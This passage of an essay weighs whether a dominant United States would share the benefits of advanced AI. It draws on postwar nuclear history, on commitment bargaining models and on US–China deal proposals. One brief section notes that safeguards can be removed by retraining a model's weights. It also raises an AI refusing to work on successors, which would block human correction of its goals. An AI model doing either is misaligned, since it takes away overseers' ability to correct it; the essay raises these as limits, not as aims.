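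People who draw lessons for AI from the plan's failure often suggest a less ambitious approach. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the failure shows how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, and calls for agreements that make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch's Authority.

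The United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited their nuclear weapons by treaty in 1972. By then each could destroy the other, and each could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. Neither had to disarm first and trust the other to follow. One success under those conditions doesn't prove that equality is necessary, but it is some evidence against the advice to win first and negotiate afterwards. In 1946 the United States tried to negotiate from far ahead, and its lead was one of the main reasons the Soviets didn't trust its offer.

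## Sharing the benefits of atomic energy and of AI

The Soviet Union was a rival, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence of how the United States shares with its friends. Britain had a much stronger claim on American generosity, because its scientists had helped to start the bomb project and President Franklin Roosevelt had promised it a lasting part in the work. What Britain received after the war is therefore a good test of whether a dominant America would share the benefits of its technology.

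### Roosevelt's two promises

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need only a moderate amount of enriched uranium. By July 1941 a British committee had set out how to build one. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, meaning the United States, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

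A year later Britain couldn't spare the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The American project had grown enormous, and its leaders saw little reason to let the British in.

Churchill and Roosevelt reached an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. They would exchange scientific research freely but make separate arrangements for information about large plants. Because the United States was paying for most of the work, its president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president thought "fair and just".

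The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over the use of the weapon but let the American president decide what would be a fair share of atomic energy's peaceful benefits. Aschenbrenner's proposal to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence would put other countries in much the same position, but would not give them a veto.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a note that went further. Under it, "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt told nobody in his government. After he died, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. The American original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone assumed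 that "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had to do with ships.

### How Congress ended the partnership

Truman made his own promise in November 1945, when he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a briefing paper by a State Department adviser, describes how they soon disagreed about what this meant. Britain announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium and asked for American help. American officials disliked the idea of a plutonium plant in a country so exposed to attack. They also said they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, where it might upset the talks on international control.

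Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that the Americans cooperated over uranium, which benefited them, but held back on work that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him that he was promising to help design and build reactors.

Truman's reading had some basis, since even the wartime agreement had treated large plants separately. But Roosevelt had promised full collaboration for commercial purposes, and a country can't run an atomic industry with basic science alone.

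Congress then settled the argument by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed in August. The Act banned exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission couldn't give any foreign government fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels reactors and bombs. An American who passed secret reactor data to a British colleague to help Britain risked twenty years in prison, or death if he meant to harm the United States and a jury recommended it.

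The Act allowed exceptions for treaties that the Senate approved and for later agreements that Congress approved. The Quebec Agreement, the Hyde Park note and the November memorandum didn't qualify, because presidents had made them without congressional approval and before the Act became law.

Few members of Congress could have known they were cancelling the Quebec Agreement, since Congress didn't learn of it until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). Senator McMahon is said to have told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no Act if senators had seen the agreement. McMahon's original bill had allowed some exchange of scientific information. Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in March the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project. Brown records that the section of the bill headed "Dissemination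 of Information" became "Control of Information".

This history makes the Americans look less treacherous, but it doesn't make the sharing claim more plausible. Roosevelt was probably sincere, and Congress wasn't trying to punish Britain. Britain still lost its share, because one branch of government had made the promise and another, worried about spies, had the power to cancel it.

The United States did share one peaceful use of atomic energy during its monopoly. Reactors produce radioactive materials, called *radioisotopes*, that doctors and biologists use as tracers. The Act let the commission distribute them for medicine and research, and in September 1947 it began sending them abroad, starting with Australia. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, opposed the exports, and in 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper attacked a shipment to Norway. The programme went ahead anyway and helped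 scientists in many countries. The programme was cheap for the United States, and the isotopes were of almost no use to anyone building a bomb.

### Why Britain built its own bomb

Britain was already moving towards an atomic bomb before the Atomic Energy Act, although people sometimes say the Act caused the British bomb. In November 1945 Churchill told Parliament that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs. Nobody challenged him, according to *What's the Context* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog. A chronology from the British Academy shows that ministers authorised a reactor to make plutonium that December, eight months before the Act.

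The decision was expensive for a nearly bankrupt country. In October 1946 the two main economic ministers argued that Britain couldn't afford £30–40 million over five years for an enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he won. On 8 January 1947 a small committee of ministers met once, without the economic ministers, and authorised work on the weapon itself. Bevin told them that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly.

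The Act made that decision easier by removing the cheaper alternatives. Britain might otherwise have settled for a share in American production, or for a few bombs from a joint stockpile in Canada. The United States also had no treaty duty to defend Britain until NATO was founded in 1949. The historian Margaret Gowing concluded that if the British wanted to be sure of atomic protection, they had to make the bomb themselves. They tested one in October 1952.

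Britain had about as much reason as any country to trust the United States, yet its ministers spent money they didn't have on their own atomic project so that they wouldn't have to rely on it. Aschenbrenner expects a much wider group of countries, including some that distrust Washington, to give up their own superintelligence projects in return for benefits. Those able to build superintelligence themselves may well decide, as Bevin did, not to depend on the United States.

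### Trading away the veto

By late 1947 the American bomb programme was short of uranium. Since July 1946 the United States and Britain had split new ore equally, and Britain, which had no large reactors running yet, had stockpiled about 3,200 tons. Leading members of Congress had also discovered that the Quebec Agreement barred the United States from using the bomb without British consent.

Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting that November between Robert Lovett, the State Department's second-ranking official, and two unhappy Republican senators, Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg. Lovett said the British had wanted a veto partly because an American atomic attack in Europe would expose them to reprisals. He planned to end the veto and move most of Britain's uranium to the United States. Vandenberg approved, but said that if Lovett failed, he would feel obliged to propose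 conditions on long-term American aid to Britain.

Lovett therefore hurried the talks. In a December telegram he wrote that they were urgent because the dispute might otherwise enter the congressional debate on aid to Europe, and he wanted Bevin to know this. Britain was running out of dollars, so Bevin would hardly have needed to be told that its aid was at risk.

In January 1948 Lovett described the result to the congressional committee on atomic energy in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948). He said the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to give up a single pound of ore, but went home midway and returned ready to agree. The United States would get everything the Belgian Congo produced for two years and could draw on the British stockpile. The requirement for British consent ended. In return, Britain would receive information in nine areas, as far as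 American law allowed. Lovett said even this exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor" because "we stand to learn more than we give".

Lovett's account also contains the best case for the deal. Britain had no bombs of its own, and Lovett's negotiators argued that no part of the Western world would be safe if American bomb production suffered. British ministers had good reason to accept this argument. The deal also freed them from the clause that let the American president set the terms for their atomic industry. But Arneson later wrote that the Americans shared less under the new arrangement than the British wanted, while the uranium allocations were satisfactory and consistently gave the United States most of the ore.

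Six months after Britain gave up its veto, American B-29s arrived there in response to the Berlin blockade, and American bombers stayed on. The British faced the risk of the reprisals Lovett had mentioned, with no formal say over an American attack that might provoke them. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that the use of the bomb in Korea was under consideration, Attlee flew to Washington.

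According to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950), Truman told Attlee that he wouldn't consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down wouldn't make it better. Truman's staff had advised him to make no commitment that restricted the United States. The next day they drafted a public statement that expressed only his desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave to Washington but kept it in their own.

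Britain recovered its partnership only after the American monopoly ended. Congress relaxed the ban slightly in *Public Law 235* (1951), two years after the Soviet test. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 alarmed Americans, and in July 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share bomb designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain was the only country that qualified. It had built an atomic bomb after the United States refused to help it, and had since tested a hydrogen bomb.

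### The Marshall Plan

While the US government was bargaining hard over uranium, it was also preparing one of the most generous foreign aid programmes in history. In June 1947 the secretary of state, George Marshall, offered to help rebuild Europe. *The Marshall Plan* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) puts the total aid at about $13.3 billion between 1948 and 1951, or $143 billion in 2017 dollars, for sixteen countries. That was a little over one per cent of US output in those years. The same share today would be roughly $350 billion a year.

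Most of this was a gift. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, an economic history, explains that officials kept loans low because Europeans would have struggled to find the dollars to repay them. Britain received about $3.2 billion, more than any other country. The money also helped West Germany and Italy, which had been enemies three years earlier, and it strengthened industries that later took customers from American ones. A government that only wanted to exploit its position would have spent much less.

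The aid came with conditions. Sixteen governments met in Paris and asked for $19 billion, and the State Department accepted their programme only after they promised to meet production targets, stabilise their currencies and work harder to reduce trade barriers. Each country also had to sign an agreement with the United States, as the British government told Parliament in June 1948 (Hansard, 1948). When a government received American goods, it paid their value in its own currency into a special fund, which it could spend only with American approval.

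These terms were strict but mostly reasonable. Some economists think the policies Europe adopted to get the money did more good than the money itself. Still, the United States kept control of the programme. William Clayton, the State Department official whose memorandum helped shape Marshall's speech, had written that "the United States must run this show".

American motives were mixed. In the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948*, Congress promised measures "consistent with the maintenance of the strength and stability of the United States". Officials feared that Communist parties would come to power in France and Italy. They also expected American exports to fall, because Europeans were running out of dollars to buy them. Marshall's invitation didn't exclude the Soviet Union, but Moscow refused it and made its satellites refuse too. It objected to revealing its economic plans and argued that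 the Americans only wanted to sell more goods.

Mixed motives are no reason to fault the Marshall Plan. The leading country in Kindleberger's theory also helps others partly out of self-interest, and wheat feeds starving people whatever the sender's reasons. But to predict how a dominant America would behave, we need to know how much of its past generosity depended on having a rival.

The record of the 1940s suggests that a lot of it did. During the war the United States supplied its allies through the Lend-Lease programme. Truman cut it off within days of Japan's defeat, and Britain's finances collapsed. Large-scale aid to Western Europe resumed in 1948, after the Soviet Union had replaced Germany and Japan as the threat.

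One good counterexample is the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which spent almost $4 billion on food, medicine and equipment. The United States paid nearly three-quarters of the cost between 1943 and 1947. Much of the aid went to China, Poland and Yugoslavia, and some to Soviet Ukraine. It helped people whose governments were often unfriendly, and much of it arrived when competition with a rival did not seem to require it. But the United States withdrew its support as relations with Moscow worsened, partly because other countries had too much say over where American money went. Clayton's line about running the show was a warning against repeating the experience.

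Between 1946 and 1951 the United States gave Britain more aid than it gave any other country, but refused to tell it how to build a reactor. These policies were fairly consistent. The wheat, tobacco and machinery it gave away cost money but didn't reduce its military lead, and it kept the technology that the lead depended on. With AI, it would be harder to separate useful goods from military technology. A model that designs medicines can often help design weapons too, so a cautious government could withhold many useful things for the same reason that Congress withheld reactor data.

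### "The only path that's been shown to work"

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues from a later precedent that the United States should use its lead in AI to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. He writes that it did this with nuclear weapons, offering help with peaceful uses in exchange for a non-proliferation regime backed by American military power, and that "it's the only path that's been shown to work".

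The bargain he describes did happen. In his *Atoms for Peace* speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow peaceful cooperation by formal agreement. Under the current U.S. Code, that cooperation still excludes information about the design of atomic weapons. The United States then helped dozens of countries build research reactors, often paying half the cost, up to $350,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith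 towards disarmament.

All of this came after the monopoly.

| Year | American policy | Other countries that had tested a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan; Atomic Energy Act bans industrial exchange | None |
| 1948 | Britain gives up its veto and much of its uranium | None |
| 1953 | Atoms for Peace | Soviet Union, Britain |
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Soviet Union, Britain |
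| 1958 | Bomb designs for Britain | Soviet Union, Britain |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Soviet Union, Britain, France, China |

Eisenhower gave his speech four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. His officials worried that other countries would otherwise turn to Moscow for reactors, and the Soviets did start offering them in 1955. American and Soviet negotiators put forward identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967 because both governments wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from third countries. Moscow was most concerned about West Germany.

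When the United States was furthest ahead in the nuclear race, it made an offer that its rival refused and passed a law against sharing nuclear information. The successful bargain came later, when the two hostile powers could each destroy much of the other. Neither had won the race when they agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

The best defence of Aschenbrenner is that his precedent concerns those other countries. The United States had an enormous lead over Sweden, Japan and Brazil in 1968, and used it much as he describes. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American protection persuaded Japan and West Germany that they didn't need their own, and American threats to withdraw support helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Reactors and isotopes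 probably mattered less than protection, but they gave governments something to show their voters. The United States also had roughly three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when the treaty opened for signature, so it arguably negotiated from a healthy lead.

With that defence, the precedent holds for the outer circle of countries in Aschenbrenner's plan, but not for China, which he expects to accept the same kind of deal. China tested a bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. The nearest equivalent of the 1968 bargain would be an agreement in which the United States and China both keep advanced AI and together restrict its spread.

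In his footnotes, Aschenbrenner argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both sides still had thousands of weapons, so neither could overwhelm the other by cheating. He uses this to explain why an AI treaty would be unstable, and he may be right. But it also means that the nuclear arrangements he admires depended on neither side having the kind of decisive advantage he wants for the United States.

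"Only" is also too strong. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same ban to every member, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile. Syria still used chemical weapons, but countries have not always kept the nuclear rules either. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made with a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes.

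The treaty's record on sharing is mixed too. Members did get reactors, training and medical isotopes. The nuclear powers have far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but they still have about 12,000, more than half a century after promising to work towards disarmament. Countries that kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons have complained about this at successive review conferences, but they have had no way to enforce the disarmament promise.

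### What the United States offers other countries now

American policy on foreign access to AI has so far mainly concerned sales. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries could buy none. The rule would also have required licences to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, saying it would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class.

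In July 2025 Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI. *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the order's aims as advancing American leadership and making other countries less dependent on AI from adversaries. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, the Commerce Department's trade agency invited groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data, models, security and applications. It had received 78 proposals when the application period closed, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

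Companies with approved packages get help from American officials in finding buyers, priority for export licences and referrals for federal financing, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* adds that foreign companies can join the groups unless they are located in China or controlled from there, so a Korean chip-maker or a French software company could earn part of the profit. Countries without such companies can take part as buyers.

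The administration presents this as serving American interests rather than as charity. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the department's under secretary for trade, said that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. The reasoning is that countries that don't build on American chips and models will build on Chinese ones. That is a sensible commercial strategy, and it may well spread useful technology faster than an aid programme would.

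Some buyers of American chips have had to offer more than the purchase price. When the United States agreed in May 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates import large numbers of advanced chips, the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as their own and to align their security rules with Washington's. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the American government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Under the Marshall Plan, by contrast, the American government paid for American goods to go to foreigners.

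Access to the newest models depends largely on the companies that make them. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, alongside its American counterpart. The companies granted that access voluntarily. Like Roosevelt's promises, the access doesn't rest on any act of Congress, and a law or export rule written after a spying scandal could end it. None of these arrangements gives other countries a claim on the profits of American AI, or a say in how the United States uses it.

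How much a country gains from American AI depends heavily on what else it could buy. Suppose an American package is worth 100 to Kenya, while a Chinese one is worth 60 and costs 20. Kenya would gain 40 from the Chinese package, so an American seller can charge at most 60, which also leaves Kenya with 40. If the American package improves until it is worth 200, the seller can charge 160, and Kenya still gains only 40. If the Chinese package disappears, the seller can charge nearly the full 200. A decisive American lead would remove the alternative that guarantees Kenya its share.

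The United States might charge less because it wants friends, as it did in 1948, but at that time it had a rival to keep those friends away from. American companies now also compete with each other, which lowers prices for everyone and may be the best reason to expect the benefits of AI to spread. Aschenbrenner wants a single government-run project to build superintelligence. If that project also controlled sales, Kenya would have only one seller.

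## How a dominant state could make its promises believable

If an American president promised Kenya a fair price for AI and then raised it, Kenya would lose money. China's leaders have more to fear from a broken promise, because a dominant United States could remove them from power. They also have to decide whether to believe American promises before the United States becomes dominant, while they can still attack. Even an America with good intentions could therefore provoke a war if it failed to convince them.

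Better information wouldn't necessarily prevent that war. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that two states can end up fighting even when each knows the other's strength and aims, if power is shifting fast enough between them. Both would prefer a bargain, but the rising state will be able to demand more in a few years whatever it signs today, so the other state may choose to fight while it still can. To avoid this, the rising state needs to make a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe it will keep even when it would gain by breaking it.

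Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a commitment about AI. They call threatening another country's survival *trampling*, and by restraint they mean that the United States wouldn't do this even if its AI made it easy. This is a weaker commitment than the restraint claim, since a country that hands over its minerals under threat has still survived. They doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is likely to be possible, but a Chinese government that wrongly believed one was possible might still attack. They see reassuring Beijing as in America's own interest, because war with China would do Americans enormous harm even if they won.

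Patell and Guest argue that government promises matter even though private companies build most American AI, because the government can buy what the companies make and rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the state. They cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind as an extension of American state power.

### When a rival would attack

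A simple inequality shows how much trust a rival needs. Let *p* be the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage, *q* the chance that it then abuses it, *L* the rival's loss if it does, and *W* the cost to the rival of going to war now. If war would certainly stop the American project, the rival does better to attack when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *W*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 100 and *W* is 20. If the American advantage is certain, the rival holds back only if it puts the chance of abuse below 20 per cent. If the advantage has a 30 per cent chance of arriving, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, so the rival could think abuse more likely than not and still wait. Patell and Guest derive the condition for a certain advantage in an appendix, and they argue that reassurance becomes much more feasible once the rival has realistic doubts about the advantage.

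The rival's losses from attacking matter as much as the chance of an American victory. This table gives the highest chance of abuse that the rival would tolerate.

| What the rival could do | Cost to the rival | If the advantage is certain | If it has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotage data centres | 2 | 2% | 7% |
| Go to war | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| Go to war and expect nuclear retaliation | 60 | 60% | Any |

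A rival that expects nuclear retaliation will tolerate a high risk of abuse before it attacks. If the attack is sabotage, a rival has so little to lose that it might act on slight suspicion. These figures assume that the attack works. If it has only an even chance of stopping the project, the rival can expect to gain half as much from trying and will tolerate twice the risk of abuse.

The chance of an American advantage would also change during the race. Suppose Beijing puts the risk of abuse at 50 per cent throughout. With a war cost of 20, it waits while the chance of an American advantage is below 40 per cent and attacks once it is higher, even though its opinion of the United States hasn't changed. So as the United States pulls ahead, it has to become more trusted to stay as safe as it was.

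Researchers disagree about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest put Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at the pessimistic end. Researchers at the optimistic end argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025 that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

### Why good behaviour today proves little

A country can behave well for decades and still leave its rivals guessing. Patell and Guest give two reasons.

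They call the first the *power shift problem*. The United States behaves as it does today partly because other countries can hurt it, so its current conduct may be a poor guide to how it would act if they couldn't. Penalties would also shrink relative to its economy. A fine of $300 billion is about one per cent of American annual output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same fine would be a tenth of one per cent, and a president might pay it without much thought.

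The *type shift problem* is that a state's aims change. Most models of signalling between states give each state a fixed type, such as restrained or aggressive, which the others try to identify. But elections replace presidents, and people who come close to enormous power may start to want things they didn't before. Even if China's leaders judge the current president correctly, they could misjudge the president who eventually holds the advantage.

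If each term carries a 5 per cent chance that the president would abuse the advantage, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one such president is 19 per cent over four terms and 23 per cent over five. A rival that tolerates a 20 per cent risk would therefore accept an American lead lasting sixteen years but not one lasting twenty. Patell and Guest argue, in favour of reassurance, that a promise may need to hold only until the rival catches up or finds some other protection. That helps with a lead measured in months, the kind Anthropic wants, but not with one meant to be permanent.

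### Paying to be believed

States often try to prove their intentions by doing something costly. A government that mobilises its army in a crisis, for example, takes on costs that a bluffing government might not. Patell and Guest take four kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek and ask whether any of them would help a country on its way to a decisive advantage prove its intentions.

To illustrate their formal model, suppose the United States would lose 20 from a war now. An aggressive America would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage later, and a restrained one would gain nothing by doing so.

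*Sunk costs* are costs that a state pays immediately and can't recover, however it behaves later. Suppose Washington gives away a huge sum to show goodwill. A restrained America would pay up to 20, because avoiding the war is worth that much to it. An aggressive America would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance to gain 50. Any sum large enough to deter an aggressive America would deter a restrained one first, so Beijing learns nothing from the spending. In an ordinary crisis, bluffers tend to drop out first because they care less about the prize, but here a deceptive state gains more from being believed than an honest one does.

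*Installment costs* fall due later, again regardless of behaviour, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. They fail for the same reason.

*Tying hands* means arranging a penalty that a state suffers only if it breaks its word, usually by promising in public. If the penalty is above 50, even an aggressive America keeps its promise, and Beijing no longer needs to know which kind of America it faces. A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States had profited from it. Foreign governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it again, which a dominant state might not mind. Losing the world's admiration would also be a penalty, but Patell and Guest don't think it would be large enough.

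In one unusual case, an aggressive state could reveal itself by refusing to make the promise. If it feared being overtaken so much that it preferred war now to holding an advantage it couldn't use, it would refuse when the penalty was 70 or more.

*Reducible costs* are costs that a state incurs now and recovers by behaving well. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it attacked. Money is a poor choice, because an aggressive government could wait until it had its deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet indefinitely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy them.

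This is probably the most promising of the four, because it doesn't rely on anyone's anger. But the deposit has to be worth more than world domination, and Congress is unlikely to send that much abroad. If the US could defeat China, it could also take its chips back from the host by force. The host might destroy them at the first sign of an attack, though, so the US would have to strike China and the host at the same time.

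### Removing the ability to attack

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, an approach Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build AI that can't design new superweapons, or AI that can design them but refuses to, even if the president orders it. A rival that was sure of the guarantee wouldn't need to consider American character.

Nobody knows how to build an AI system that reliably refuses prohibited requests. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also remove its refusals with a little more training. Chinese inspectors would therefore have to check the copies in daily use as well as the original.

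They would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret systems, which might require tracking chips across the whole country. Washington would worry that inspectors thorough enough to do this would learn how to build better AI, much as Moscow worried in 1946 that a uranium survey would reveal targets to American bombers.

Even if the inspections worked, an AI that does only ordinary science might invent something that makes a good weapon. The guarantee would therefore have to cover inventions too, which could block a lot of useful research. AI systems also help to build newer ones, and each could refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same guarantee. But then people might be unable to correct a badly written rule, and many safety researchers think humans must keep the ability to change an AI's goals.

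Patell and Guest instead consider locking the weapons, using an idea from Eric Drexler's 1987 book on nanotechnology. His *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Most of the American arsenal would have to work this way, since China would otherwise worry about the rest. Each side would also have a reason to fool the sensors, the Americans by faking a Chinese attack to unlock their weapons and the Chinese by hiding a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler lock might be harder to fool, such as one that switches a missile off over Chinese territory, because it would only need to detect the missile's location.

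Another proposal is *automatic degradation*, under which good evidence of an American first strike would trigger, for example, a power cut at important military data centres. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which brought United Nations sanctions back automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025. It worked, but Iran is much weaker than the countries enforcing the agreement, and nobody has tried anything similar on a superpower.

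Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty now, and they aren't sure it should.

### Smaller steps for Washington

The measures the government could begin soon are much weaker. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. The Pentagon could pledge to use secret weapons developed with AI only against aggressors, and tell more members of Congress about them.

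Congress could also require a president to consult it before using force, but the wording would need care. A 2014 bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces lasting more than a week", which might leave out a drone attack that ended the same afternoon. A president can also order covert action, in which the government hides its role, and in extraordinary circumstances tell only eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest tightening those exceptions.

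Each of these steps could backfire. New rules for AI superweapons lower a rival's estimate of *q*, but they also raise its estimate of *p* by suggesting that such weapons are coming. Most of the steps are also easy to reverse. A president's successor can cancel a no-first-strike rule, and the type shift problem is about successors.

These measures could still matter when the outcome is uncertain. With a 30 per cent chance of an American advantage and a war cost of 20, a rival attacks if it thinks abuse is 70 per cent likely but not if it thinks abuse is 60 per cent likely. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures for this reason. They concede that probably nothing on their list would be enough if the rival is sure that the United States will win and wants to trample others.

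### Arrangements that need less trust

Other designs depend less on American character because they either let someone else block the United States or prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage.

#### A coalition with vetoes

Aschenbrenner expects his inner circle of allies to be a helpful check, but a check works only if the allies can refuse. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a future American government wants to abuse its position, and that two allies must each agree before it can. If each has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the other, the risk of abuse falls to 10 per cent. Real allies would share many of the same fears and depend on the same protector, so their decisions wouldn't be independent and the risk would fall by less.

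Britain had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb and gave it up in 1948, when it needed American aid. A veto lasts longer if its holder physically controls something the other state needs in order to act. Between 1959 and 1963, the Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain needed two keys to launch, one held by a British officer and one by an American. For AI, the closest equivalent to a key may be control over the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could threaten to withhold the machines and chips, at least until the United States could make its own.

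Vetoes resemble the self-binding that Ikenberry described, so they share its weakness. The leader has less need to accept them as it gets stronger. They also protect some countries better than others. A European ally would surely block an attack on Denmark, but Beijing couldn't be as confident that an alliance of democracies would block an attempt to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party.

#### A joint international project

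Several governments could build the most advanced AI together, so that no single state owned it. The United States has shared a leading technology in roughly this way before. In 1964 it helped found Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, and an American company held about 61 per cent of the shares. An agreement in force from 1973 capped any one member's votes at 40 per cent.

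Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes give up a majority. But its satellites carried telephone calls and television and threatened nobody. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A joint AI project without China might therefore do a lot to reassure the Netherlands but little to reassure China. A project that included China would give the United States and China access to the same technology, but each would have to be sure that the other wasn't secretly running a better project.

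#### A deal between the United States and China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries regulate AI together. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, summarized it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He describes an agreement meant to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat.

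The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make. They would then find the existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides could inspect. The forecasters estimate that the search would find 98.5 per cent of them. A government that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as good as the best humans.

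Beijing might agree to the deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. The deal lowers *p* in the inequality. If hidden chips gave the United States a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage, China's expected loss would be at most 10, even if abuse of that advantage were certain. That is less than the war cost of 20, so China could wait without trusting the United States.

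China would still have to trust the chip count, and the inspection equipment would take a year or two to develop. Visits to data centres would reveal targets, as in 1946, but data centres the size of small cities are already hard to hide. The agreement would also have to cover growth. If the two economies started out equal and the American one grew by 150 per cent a year while the Chinese one grew by 100 per cent, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, so the plan confines AI-driven growth to zones that both countries monitor.

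Alexander does not expect such a deal to last. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. He also points out that the Iran agreement barely lasted two years. To deal with changes of leadership, both countries in the scenario put thoroughly tested AI in charge of their nuclear weapons around 2040, so that it could refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. This would solve the type shift problem by taking the decision away from people, if anyone could prove that the AI was trustworthy.

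The plan also assumes, without argument, an American president wise enough to offer parity while the United States is ahead. Other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they would be observers without real votes. A country like Brazil would then face two dominant powers instead of one.

#### A balance kept by sabotage

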